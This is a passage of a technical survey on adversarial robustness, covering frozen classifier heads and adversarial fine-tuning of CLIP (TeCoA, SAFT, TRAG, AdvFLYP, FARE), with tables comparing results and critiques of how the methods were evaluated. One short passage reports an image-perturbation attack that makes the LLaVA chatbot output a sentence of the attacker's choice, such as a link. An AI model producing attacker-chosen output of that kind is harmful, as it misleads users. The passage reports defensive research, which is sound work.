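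The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so gains of about a point are hard to judge. Differences in training details can change scores by as much. Under AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 scored 1.5 points lower in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in this paper. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also chose the loss weights for Adv-DPNP separately for each dataset after a small search, while the other methods kept the settings from their original papers.

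At smaller budgets on CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP beats adversarial training under AutoAttack by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 4/255, and by 0.2 points at 6/255. On CIFAR-10-C, whose images have noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, it raises average accuracy from 76.16% to 76.73%. That gain is slightly smaller than the one on undistorted images, so the method does not seem to give extra protection against corruption.

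Adv-DPNP's largest improvement is against perturbations whose absolute changes sum to at most 2000/255, a limit that favours changing a few pixels a lot. Its accuracy is 55.11%, compared with 52.39% for MART and 51.04% for adversarial training. But a normally trained network still has 40.77% accuracy under the same PGD attack, so the attack is probably too weak to rank the defences reliably.

### Hypersphere embedding as a baseline

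Hypersphere embedding keeps the head fully trainable but removes the effect of length. It rescales every feature and weight vector to length 1, so the score of class $k$ becomes the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them. The training loss then multiplies the cosines by a scale $s$ and handicaps the correct class by a margin $m$:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}} .$$

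With the usual settings of $s=15$ and $m=0.2$, a feature with a cosine of 0.6 to its correct weight vector counts as if the cosine were 0.4. The network must therefore separate the classes by a wider angle to reach the same loss.

Pang, Yang and colleagues report that hypersphere embedding raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 53.97% to 59.36% under 20-step PGD. Most of this gain came from the attack's loss, which left out the training scale and margin. When they included both in the attack, accuracy dropped to 55.25%, and with 500 steps the lead over ordinary adversarial training was 0.9 points.

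The scale of the scores probably explains the difference. Raw cosines lie between −1 and 1, so softmax assigns similar probabilities to all classes. A cross-entropy attack then pushes the feature towards every wrong class instead of mainly the nearest one. This is the opposite of the saturation that hid the weakness of the clean-trained frozen heads, but both make PGD less effective. Two ablations fit this explanation. Under 20-step PGD, normalising only the features gave 54.46% and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, while normalising both gave 58.95%.

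*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) later compared hypersphere embedding with adversarial training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Hypersphere embedding scored 2.9 points higher under 20-step PGD but 0.3 points lower under AutoAttack (23.55% against 23.89%). The slight lead of hypersphere embedding over Adv-DPNP on CIFAR-100 therefore does not show that normalisation reliably improves robustness.

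### Similar gains without a lock

Fakorede and colleagues' method, Angular-AT, trains a normalised head with two extra loss terms. One penalises the squared angle between a perturbed feature and the weight vector of its correct class, and the other pushes each weight vector away from its nearest neighbour. These terms resemble the pull and repulsion in Adv-DPNP, but Angular-AT's head is fully trainable and learns from perturbed images.

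They tested each term with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using four random seeds:

| Training loss | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on normalised scores | 50.97 ± 0.28 |
| With pull | 53.10 ± 0.19 |
| With repulsion | 51.15 ± 0.19 |
| With pull and repulsion | 52.69 ± 0.24 |

The pull adds 2.1 points, while the repulsion makes no clear difference. Ordinary adversarial training reached 51.80% on this network, 1.3 points less than training with the pull.

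On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the full Angular-AT method beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.9 points on clean images and 1.4 under AutoAttack. Adv-DPNP gained 1.9 and 0.4 points over its own baseline on the same dataset. The training recipes differ, so these results don't establish which method is better, but they do show that a head exposed to perturbed images can bring a robust gain at least as large as Adv-DPNP's.

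### The angles between prototypes

Adv-DPNP's class weight vectors come very close to forming a simplex. The table gives the average angle between each vector and its nearest neighbor, then the smallest angle between any two vectors, both in degrees. The last row is the theoretical value for a simplex.

| Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 smallest | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
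| Adversarial training | 73.85 | 64.92 | 69.44 | 53.02 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 83.42 | 73.21 | 73.39 | 60.02 |
| TRADES | 80.31 | 74.05 | 73.85 | 59.52 |
| Adv-DPNP | 95.32 | 94.51 | 89.90 | 89.52 |
| Simplex | 96.38 | 96.38 | 90.58 | 90.58 |

The head from ordinary adversarial training is still far from a simplex after 110 passes, though Su and colleagues found one after 400. At normal training lengths, presetting the head to a simplex would therefore change its geometry considerably. Adv-DPNP's learned head comes within two degrees of a simplex, most likely because of the repulsion term. This suggests that the head could have been frozen as a simplex from the start.

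The improved geometry adds little robustness. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation falls from 0.161 for adversarial training to 0.084 for Adv-DPNP, but PGD accuracy rises by only 0.9 points. Hypersphere embedding also has wider angles than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but lower accuracy on clean and perturbed images.

The features also remain far from their prototypes. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divide the distance between neighbouring prototypes by the average distance from the features to their own prototype, and get 1.68 for clean images and 1.62 for perturbed ones. Neighbouring prototypes are about 59 units apart, so the average clean feature is about 35 units from its prototype and the average perturbed feature about 37. The half-distance guarantee applies only below 30 units, so it does not cover the average image even before an attack.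 A feature vector of all zeros would be only slightly further from the prototype, at 40 units.

The final ReLU in a standard ResNet-18 may be one cause, since non-negative features cannot fully reach prototypes that are more than 90 degrees apart. Adversarial training has a much lower ratio, about 0.6, but the comparison is unfair because the adversarial training loss does not push weight vectors and features toward similar lengths.

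### Gradient-masking checks

The paper's checks show no sign of serious gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500 lowers accuracy from 53.33% to 52.45%, and raising the number of random starts from 1 to 20 lowers it from 53.25% to 52.79%. PGD accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows. Accuracy is 53.39% under an attack on the full training loss, compared with 53.68% under an attack on cross-entropy.

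The attack on the training loss is a weak adaptive test, because it can increase the squared pull by changing the feature in ways that affect no score. AutoAttack provides better evidence, and it suits this model well because the network has no unusual component at test time. Adv-DPNP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. The drop is almost exactly the same for adversarial training and far larger for the released MMC network.

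### The missing controls

None of the experiments isolates the effect of keeping perturbed images from updating the prototypes. The paper never lets perturbed images update them for comparison, and it never removes a term from the loss. The whole gain could therefore come from pulling features toward the prototypes, as Angular-AT's results suggest, or from including clean images in training, which the adversarial training baseline never does.

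Adding clean images also has side effects. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) studied a similar loss, which combines classification on clean and perturbed images with a penalty for differences between them. It found that the penalty's gradient can conflict with the classification gradient. It also found a problem with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using batch statistics, because these statistics differ between clean and perturbed images. Its remedy includes normalising the two kinds of image separately. The Adv-DPNP paper does not describe separate normalisation, so this problem could also be hiding part of any benefit from the lock.

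Four additional networks would separate these effects:

- A fully trainable head with the same loss, updated by both clean and perturbed images, would measure the effect of the lock directly.
- A fully frozen simplex head with vectors of length 40 would show whether the head needs to learn at all. The repulsion term would then be constant and could be dropped.
- A network trained with the agreement term excluded from the head's update, alongside one trained with the printed algorithm, would measure the effect of the leak.
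- An ordinary head trained with cross-entropy on both kinds of image and the agreement term would show whether the prototypes add anything.

Each network would need several random seeds and a test with AutoAttack, because the differences are likely to be a point or less.

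## CLIP's text embeddings as a frozen head

Each weight vector in a head taken from CLIP comes from the name of a class, whereas the directions of a preset head have no meaning until an encoder learns to use them. OpenAI trained CLIP on more than 400 million images and their captions from the web. Researchers fine-tune the image encoder on perturbed images and keep the text encoder frozen. Because the text encoder can produce a weight vector for any class a user can describe, they also test the network on datasets it never saw in fine-tuning.

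### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which output vectors of the same length. In ViT-B/32, the small vision transformer behind most of the results below, that length is 512. To choose between $K$ classes, the user writes a prompt $t_k$ for each, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and passes it through the text encoder. An image receives the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to it. With weight vectors and features as before, this is

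$$z = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{g(t_k)}{\|g(t_k)\|}, \qquad s_k = w_k\cdot z .$$

The text embeddings, divided by the temperature $\tau$, are the weight vectors of a linear head applied to features of length 1. CLIP's $\tau$ is 0.01 after pretraining, so every weight vector has a length of 100.

That scale matters for the loss. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the right one and 0.20 with each of the others. With CLIP's scale, softmax gives the right class a probability of 0.96. Without it, the probability would be 0.0011, barely above the 0.001 of a random guess.

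Without fine-tuning, CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its average clean accuracy on 14 datasets at 62.03%. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 3.06% under ten-step PGD and 0.05% under AutoAttack.

### Replacing the head after training

Adversarially fine-tuning only CLIP's image encoder is the frozen-head problem described earlier, with the text embeddings of the training classes as $W_0$. For a new dataset, the user replaces $W_0$ with the text embeddings of the new class names and leaves the encoder unchanged. An attacker then computes gradients through the new head.

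The argument that freezing the head does not increase training loss does not apply to CLIP on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ViT-B/32 has 512 feature dimensions, so the weight vectors cannot be linearly independent, and the features have a fixed length. A learned head might well fit ImageNet better, but it would have no weight vector for a class outside ImageNet. The main reason to keep the text embeddings fixed here is therefore to allow the classes to be changed later.

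### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2023 and called it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Despite the name, its loss is ordinary cross-entropy over the prompts of all the training classes:

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot z'}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z'}} ,$$

where $z'$ is the normalised feature of the perturbed image. The attack is PGD on this loss. The training data are the 1.2 million labelled images of ImageNet. The usual budget is 1/255, a quarter of the standard one for ImageNet classifiers.

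Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran TeCoA in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* and tested it on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The table gives the ImageNet results separately from those on the other 14, in per cent. The attack is 20-step PGD at 1/255.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD-20 | 14 other datasets, clean | 14 other datasets, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
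| CLIP | 59.13 | 1.48 | 65.31 | 7.62 |
| TeCoA | 58.69 | 41.48 | 52.18 | 38.73 |

Robustness carries over to the other datasets, but clean accuracy falls by 13 points on them, while it hardly changes on ImageNet. The largest drops are on subjects that ImageNet covers thinly. Accuracy falls from 83.84% to 47.27% on Food-101 and from 52.07% to 26.59% on Stanford Cars.

Cross-entropy does not penalise the encoder for losing information that does not help separate the training classes. The next two methods discourage this loss by keeping the encoder close to the original CLIP. PMG-AFT (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) penalises the KL divergence between the model's class probabilities for a perturbed image and two references: the original CLIP's probabilities for the same perturbed image, and the model's own probabilities for the clean image. The penalty using the clean image resembles the matching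 term in TRADES. In Xing and colleagues' re-runs, PMG-AFT averaged 54.25% clean accuracy and 33.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.35% and 32.17% for TeCoA.

TGA-ZSR (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) uses attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image relates to the text embedding of the correct class, and penalises changes to them relative to the original CLIP. Its robustness is unclear. Xing and colleagues found 37.93% accuracy under PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Such a gap is usually a sign of gradient masking, but accuracy was still 38.24% under the C&W attack, which uses score differences. Two other groups measured 28.89% under AutoAttack and 37.66% under two of its four attacks, so the 0.07% figure may come from a faulty evaluation.

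There is another reason to doubt the PGD results. In their printed formulas, both Xing and colleagues and Dong and colleagues compute the attack's cross-entropy from cosines without the factor of 100. If their code does the same, PGD overstates robustness, as it did against hypersphere embedding. AutoAttack's score-difference attack avoids this problem, so the AutoAttack figures are the ones to compare.

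### Text embeddings that lie close together

Prompts built from one template share most of their words, and their embeddings can have high cosine similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with LAAT (language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training). Like TeCoA, LAAT uses the text embeddings of the classes as fixed anchors, but it spreads them apart before training the image model.

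A short calculation shows when the spreading should matter. The distance from a feature of length 1 to the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is $z\cdot(w_a-w_b)/\|w_a-w_b\|$. If the feature lies exactly in the direction of its own text embedding, and the two embeddings have cosine $\rho$, this distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

If an image's feature coincides with the text embedding of its class, its distance to the decision boundary with another class is half the distance between the two unit-length embeddings. That is 0.71 for orthogonal embeddings, 0.32 for a cosine of 0.8 and 0.16 for a cosine of 0.95, so when embeddings are close together, the feature can move only a little before the prediction changes.

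Cross-entropy does not require that. Subtracting the mean weight vector from each weight vector shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves softmax unchanged. If all pairs of classes have the same cosine, the centred vectors form a simplex. An encoder that points its features along them gets the full simplex spacing, 0.75 for ten classes, whatever the original cosine was. The score differences are smaller than with a true simplex head, but at $\rho=0.8$ and CLIP's scale of 100 the correct class still leads by 47, far more than a low cross-entropy loss requires.

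In this symmetric case, stretching the centred vectors back to their original length multiplies all score differences by one constant, which is 2.4 for ten classes at $\rho = 0.8$. Spreading the anchors this way therefore has the same effect as lowering the temperature, though LAAT's own procedure is more elaborate. Spreading the anchors can achieve more when a few classes, such as two similar dog breeds, lie much closer together than the rest. It should also help when the loss pulls features directly onto the text embeddings, because the encoder then cannot avoid crowding the features together.

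New class names need the same transformation that the trainer applies to the training classes, or the new head will not fit the encoder. None of the 2026 comparisons below includes LAAT, so how it compares with newer methods is unknown.

### Several descriptions per class: SAFT

An attack that lowers an image's similarity to one text template doesn't always lower its similarity to other descriptions of the same class. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, perturbed images of six animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a {label}". That similarity fell for every image, but similarity to richer class descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them.

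Their method, SAFT, therefore uses several descriptions of each class in both the attack and the training. A language model answers a question such as "What does a {label} look like?" many times. SAFT keeps the five answers whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the bare class name, which removes most invented details. The attack then minimises the image's average similarity to these five answers.

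The average of several cosines is itself an inner product with one vector:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f(x'),g(t^{(m)}_y)\big) = z'\cdot\bar w_y, \qquad \bar w_y = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{g(t^{(m)}_y)}{\|g(t^{(m)}_y)\|} .$$

SAFT thus still has one frozen weight vector per class, but the vector contains more information about the class. The more the embeddings of a class's descriptions differ in direction, the shorter its vector. Five descriptions whose embeddings have pairwise cosines of 0.8 give a vector of length 0.92.

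SAFT adds these descriptions to the loss of TGA-ZSR. Both methods fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. On 15 other datasets, SAFT averaged 55.27% clean accuracy and TGA-ZSR 54.58%. Under 100-step PGD at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.35% and TGA-ZSR 31.50%. The gap was smaller under AutoAttack, where SAFT averaged 30.06% and TGA-ZSR 28.89%.

Even that smaller lead is uncertain, because some models in the paper score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. PMG-AFT, for example, scores 19.17% on ImageNet under AutoAttack but 15.02% under PGD. AutoAttack should rarely be the weaker attack, so the two evaluations may also have differed in some other way.

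### Classes at several levels: the hierarchical method

Dong and colleagues change the classes, using broader labels such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal" for a wolf. When they attacked earlier robust CLIP models using these broader labels, the models had poor accuracy on them. The same perturbations also fooled the models on the original classes at a considerable rate.

Their method uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree, to find parent classes up to five levels above the original ImageNet classes. Each level has its own prompts and therefore its own head. No single image can represent a broad class such as mammals, so the method averages the features of all images in a batch that share a parent class. A single attack then perturbs the images, and slightly perturbs the text inputs, to increase a weighted sum of the losses at all levels, with less weight on broader levels.

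The training loss measures distances in hyperbolic space, where volume grows rapidly towards the edge, so a tree can be embedded with little distortion. General classes sit near the centre and specific ones near the edge. Dong and colleagues prove that the score margin between classes can grow without limit near the edge, whereas it is bounded with ordinary distances. An unbounded margin is a weak reason to expect robustness, because multiplying ordinary scores by a large constant can also make the margin as large as desired without changing any prediction.

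The head is not entirely frozen either, because training also updates the text encoder's last layer, which projects text into the shared feature space. At test time, the model compares an image with its prompts, as the earlier methods do.

On ImageNet and 14 other datasets, the method averages 62.14% clean accuracy and 42.72% under AutoAttack at 1/255. TeCoA reaches 52.62% and 37.62%. The closest competing method, from 2025, aligns subspaces of image and text features and reaches 61.70% and 42.18%, so the hierarchy adds about half a point. Training on five different class trees raises clean accuracy to 62.49% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.34% to 45.39%.

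### Captions in place of class names: AdvFLYP

AdvFLYP, Xing and colleagues' method, drops class labels and returns to the loss that CLIP was pretrained with. It takes a million images with their captions from the web. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between perturbed image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ji}/\tau}}\Big] .$$

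The first logarithm is TeCoA's cross-entropy with the captions of the batch as classes. With batches of 256, each training step has a new frozen head of 256 weight vectors. The second logarithm is the cross-entropy for matching each caption to its image among all the perturbed images. This term makes each image's loss depend on the other images, so PGD has to perturb the whole batch jointly.

Web captions are noisy, and attacks that use them can push image features far from sensible values. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties, one on class probabilities, as in PMG-AFT, and one on features. Each penalty compares the model's output for the perturbed image with its output for the clean image and with the original CLIP's output. The averages below are percentages across 14 datasets at an attack strength of 1/255.

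| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, probability penalty | 53.86 | 37.40 |
| AdvFLYP, feature penalty | 57.50 | 35.01 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 |

The paper also compares a frozen and a trainable head under the same loss, which the work on preset heads does not do. When Xing and colleagues also trained the text encoder in the full method, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 33.89% and clean accuracy from 55.84% to 53.81%. Unfreezing every remaining part of CLIP gave nearly the same result.

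They suspect that adversarial training distorts the text encoder for no benefit, since the attack only changes the images. The test goes further than unfreezing a last layer because it trains a whole text network, which changes the weight vectors of every class the model is later used on. It supports freezing the head when the head has to handle new classes, but it is weak evidence for freezing when the set of classes is fixed.

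### The October 2026 comparison

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compare eight fine-tuning methods, including their own, TRAG. They start from how each penalty treats the drift of a perturbed feature away from the original CLIP's clean feature, $\Delta = z_{\mathrm{new}}(x') - z_{\mathrm{old}}(x)$. A penalty on the squared distance weighs all directions equally. A penalty on the change in class probabilities is, for small drifts, approximately

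$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\big((w_i-w_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ are the original CLIP's probabilities. It penalises a direction only if that direction separates two classes that both have noticeable probability. Cui and colleagues measured how evenly this penalty spreads over the 512 feature dimensions and found a value of 0.026 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. That corresponds to about 13 directions. Drift in the others is almost free, even if some later set of classes depends on them.

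TRAG is designed to protect the directions that carry meaning without naming every possible class. It slightly varies the text encoder's input around each ImageNet class name and records which way the text embedding moves, and how far. Directions with more movement get larger penalties. With a fixed total penalty, the best weights in a worst-case sense are proportional to the typical size of the movement. For each image, TRAG mixes the penalties of the class names that the original CLIP scores as most similar to it, and adds the result to TeCoA's loss. The penalties are computed only once, which takes about six minutes.

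The table gives the results for ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 in training and testing. An image counts as robust if the model classifies it correctly under both PGD-type attacks from AutoAttack. FARE matches features and needs no labels. QT-AFT also matches features, but trains on detailed captions as well. AGFT replaces the correct labels with the original CLIP's softened predictions.

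| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 15 other datasets, clean | 15 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.89 | 0.27 | 65.85 | 0.36 |
| TeCoA | 55.66 | 23.25 | 48.77 | 26.54 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.19 | 32.13 | 53.61 | 31.98 |
| FARE | 56.87 | 23.80 | 57.10 | 29.71 |
| TGA-ZSR | 70.53 | 38.72 | 51.37 | 28.69 |
| QT-AFT | 55.12 | 24.41 | 56.13 | 30.22 |
| AGFT | 59.85 | 32.77 | 56.12 | 33.66 |
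| TRAG | 71.16 | 41.48 | 58.83 | 34.66 |

TRAG averages 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy over all 16 datasets, 2.5 points ahead of FARE on clean images and 1.5 ahead of AGFT under attack. Without ImageNet, the dataset it was tuned on, the leads shrink to 1.7 and 1.0 points. Both are still far larger than the variation between training runs, which is below 0.1 points over five seeds.

Cui and colleagues also replaced TRAG's penalty with a plain squared distance from the original CLIP's features, keeping TeCoA's loss and the rest of their recipe. This version reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, both higher than any of the six older methods. TRAG's weighting by the text encoder's responses adds only 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

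The older methods kept their original training recipes in this comparison. TeCoA trained for ten passes through the data with its own settings, while TRAG trained for five with a different optimiser setup and a five-step attack. No one seems to have published results for TeCoA's loss alone under the newer recipe. The plain feature penalty is the closest to a retuned baseline, and it suggests that TeCoA's 49.20% and 26.33% over the same datasets should be treated as a record of its original recipe rather than as a current baseline.

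The eighth method, AdvFLYP, appears only in a second experiment, where all eight methods fine-tune ViT-B/16 on CC3M, a set of captioned web images. ViT-B/16 is about the same size as ViT-B/32 but divides each image into smaller patches. On the same 16 classification datasets, AdvFLYP reaches 57.00% clean accuracy and 28.98% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 55.51% and 32.46% for PMG-AFT and 61.79% and 35.05% for TRAG. AdvFLYP is less robust than PMG-AFT here, when both train on captions, although it comfortably beat PMG-AFT in its own paper, where only AdvFLYP trained on captions.

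All these models remain far less robust than dedicated classifiers. TRAG keeps 32.89% accuracy on ImageNet at 3/255, while the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench average 46.69% at 4/255. Many of the RobustBench models are much larger, though.

### Four papers, four versions of TeCoA

Each of the 2026 papers ran TeCoA on ViT-B/32 at 1/255, which gives a common reference. Accuracies are averages in per cent. Every row uses AutoAttack except the last, which uses the pair of PGD-type attacks.

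| Paper | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | New method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 43.08 | 23.64 | SAFT | 55.27 | 30.06 |
| Dong and colleagues | 52.62 | 37.62 | Hierarchical | 62.14 | 42.72 |
| Xing and colleagues | 51.35 | 32.17 | AdvFLYP | 55.84 | 37.74 |
| Cui and colleagues | 56.31 | 38.43 | TRAG | 63.66 | 44.39 |

TeCoA's robust accuracy spans 15 points across papers. The test datasets differ somewhat, and SAFT fine-tunes on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet, but these differences don't explain the whole range. On CIFAR-10 alone, TeCoA fine-tuned on ImageNet has a robust accuracy of 35.39% in Xing and colleagues' paper and 63.34% in Cui and colleagues'. The attacks differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a 28-point gap. Something in the training or the image processing must differ too, and it has a larger effect than any of the new methods.

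Each of the four methods gains between 5.1 and 6.4 points of robust accuracy over the TeCoA run in the same paper. Their changes to the head and the loss have little in common, so it is hard to credit the similar gains to any one idea. Gains in clean accuracy vary more, from 4.5 points for AdvFLYP to 12.2 for SAFT.

### Do class names limit robustness on unseen classes?

A head built from 1,000 class names trains the model only to distinguish those classes. If this limits robustness elsewhere, richer text for the same images should help. Xing and colleagues came close to testing this when they had a vision-language model write a caption of up to 50 words for every ImageNet image, then fine-tuned CLIP on these captions with AdvFLYP's loss and both penalties. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

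| Images | Text | Method | ImageNet | 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | PMG-AFT | 37.17 | 33.89 |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | AdvFLYP loss | 34.34 | 36.93 |
| Web | Web captions | AdvFLYP | 29.47 | 37.74 |

With the images held fixed, captions raise the score by 3.0 points on the other datasets and lower it by 2.8 on ImageNet. Switching to web images adds only another 0.8 there. On these numbers, the richer text accounts for about four fifths of the gain on the other datasets, although Xing and colleagues stress the value of web data.

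The change of loss is unlikely to be the cause. Combining the contrastive loss with class names and the probability penalty gave 33.33% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly below PMG-AFT. However, that run was at a disadvantage because about 22% of the images in a batch of 256 ImageNet images share their class with at least one other image, and the loss then treats an identical, correct prompt as wrong. Captions remove this problem and also add detail.

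The gain is also uneven. Captions raise accuracy under attack by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on Food-101, but by only 0.1 on aircraft models, and they lower it by 1.7 on satellite images. ImageNet covers CIFAR-10's classes, such as cats, ships and lorries, in detail. An unseen dataset often contains familiar classes, so these averages are weaker evidence of robustness to attack on new classes than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

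Comparing TeCoA with FARE provides a different check, because FARE fine-tunes on ImageNet images without any text. In the October comparison at 2/255, clean accuracy on Food-101 is 64.72% for FARE and 41.83% for TeCoA. Under attack, accuracy falls to 17.74% for FARE and 11.41% for TeCoA, which is 27% of the clean accuracy in both cases. On Stanford Cars, TeCoA keeps 24% of its clean accuracy and FARE keeps 19%. Training on class names therefore seems to hurt mainly by lowering clean accuracy on unfamiliar classes, while the share of that accuracy that survives attack stays about the same.

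A penalty can prevent much of that damage. Like TeCoA, TRAG trains on ImageNet class names, but its clean accuracy is close to FARE's, at 62.78% on Food-101 and 45.29% on Stanford Cars, and it is more robust than FARE on both. With ViT-B/16, moving TRAG from ImageNet class names to CC3M captions lowered its average robust accuracy from 39.08% to 35.05%. Part of that drop must come from the change in images, since FARE, which uses neither class names nor captions, also fell, from 32.69% to 30.14%.

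## Keeping the encoder compatible with any head: FARE and LORE

TeCoA and most of its successors train the encoder through one head, then try to keep it compatible with other heads. FARE leaves the head out of the loss. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that the features of a perturbed image stay close to those the original encoder produces for the clean image. Any head that worked with the old features should then work with the new ones.

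Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed FARE to fix two faults in TeCoA. First, TeCoA trains only against the text embeddings of ImageNet's classes, so it can badly distort how images relate to other text. Second, TeCoA's loss depends only on cosines, so it stays the same if training doubles the length of an image's feature vector. Chatbots built on CLIP use the features at their original length, so such a change can disrupt them.

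### The loss

Let $f_0$ be the original encoder and $f$ the copy in training, both without normalisation. For each image, FARE minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2 .$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from the target. Training needs neither labels nor text, so it can use any collection of images.

Because the clean image is itself a permitted input ($\delta = 0$), its embedding drift, $\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2$, never exceeds the loss. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would map every training image, and every permitted perturbation of it, to the original encoder's features for the clean image.

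### What a small embedding error guarantees

Take any linear head with weight vectors $w_k$, and let $e = f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)$ be the embedding error. The score of class $k$ changes from $w_k\cdot f_0(x)$ to $w_k\cdot f(x+\delta)$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$|w_k\cdot f(x+\delta) - w_k\cdot f_0(x)| = |w_k\cdot e| \le \|w_k\|\,\|e\| .$$

The prediction depends on the lead of the top class $y$ over each rival, which changes by at most $\|w_y-w_k\|\,\|e\|$. If $s_k$ are the original scores on the clean image, the original prediction therefore survives every permitted perturbation as long as

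$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)} \;<\; \min_{k\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|} .$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the original feature to the nearest decision boundary. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the correct class scores 3 higher than the other. The feature can then move up to 2.1 units in any direction without changing the prediction. With another head, the boundaries differ and the feature can move a different distance, but the embedding error is the same, so nobody has to choose the head before training.

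CLIP's own head uses cosines, which also depend on the feature's length. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a matching bound. For any text embedding $t$,

$$|\cos(f(x),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)| \le \frac{2\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|}{\max(\|f_0(x)\|,\|f(x)\|)} .$$

The same proof works with $x+\delta$ in place of $x$ in the new encoder. Both bounds assume that the attacker can change only the image. If the attacker can also change the text that the head's weight vectors are computed from, those vectors change too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder as well.

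The argument for reusing language models is less rigorous. LLaVA, a chatbot, passes CLIP's features through a small connecting network to a language model. If the new features are close to the old ones, both networks receive nearly the inputs they were trained on and need no retraining. But no useful limit is known on how much a language model's output can change when its input changes slightly. In addition, FARE's loss covers only the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all image patches from an earlier layer. The bound does not cover those vectors, so only experiments can show whether the new encoder works in LLaVA.

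Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only LLaVA's encoder, then tested the model's captions on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. The original encoder scored 115.5 on clean images and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. A FARE encoder trained at that attack strength scored 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 for TeCoA.

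They also ran a 10,000-step attack to make LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a link to a website. It succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255.

### FARE against label-based training

The main comparison uses ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder than the ones in the previous section. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned it with both methods on ImageNet for two passes through the data, using ten-step PGD. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They then tested the encoders on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the two PGD-type attacks from AutoAttack. Accuracies are in per cent.

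| Encoder, training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
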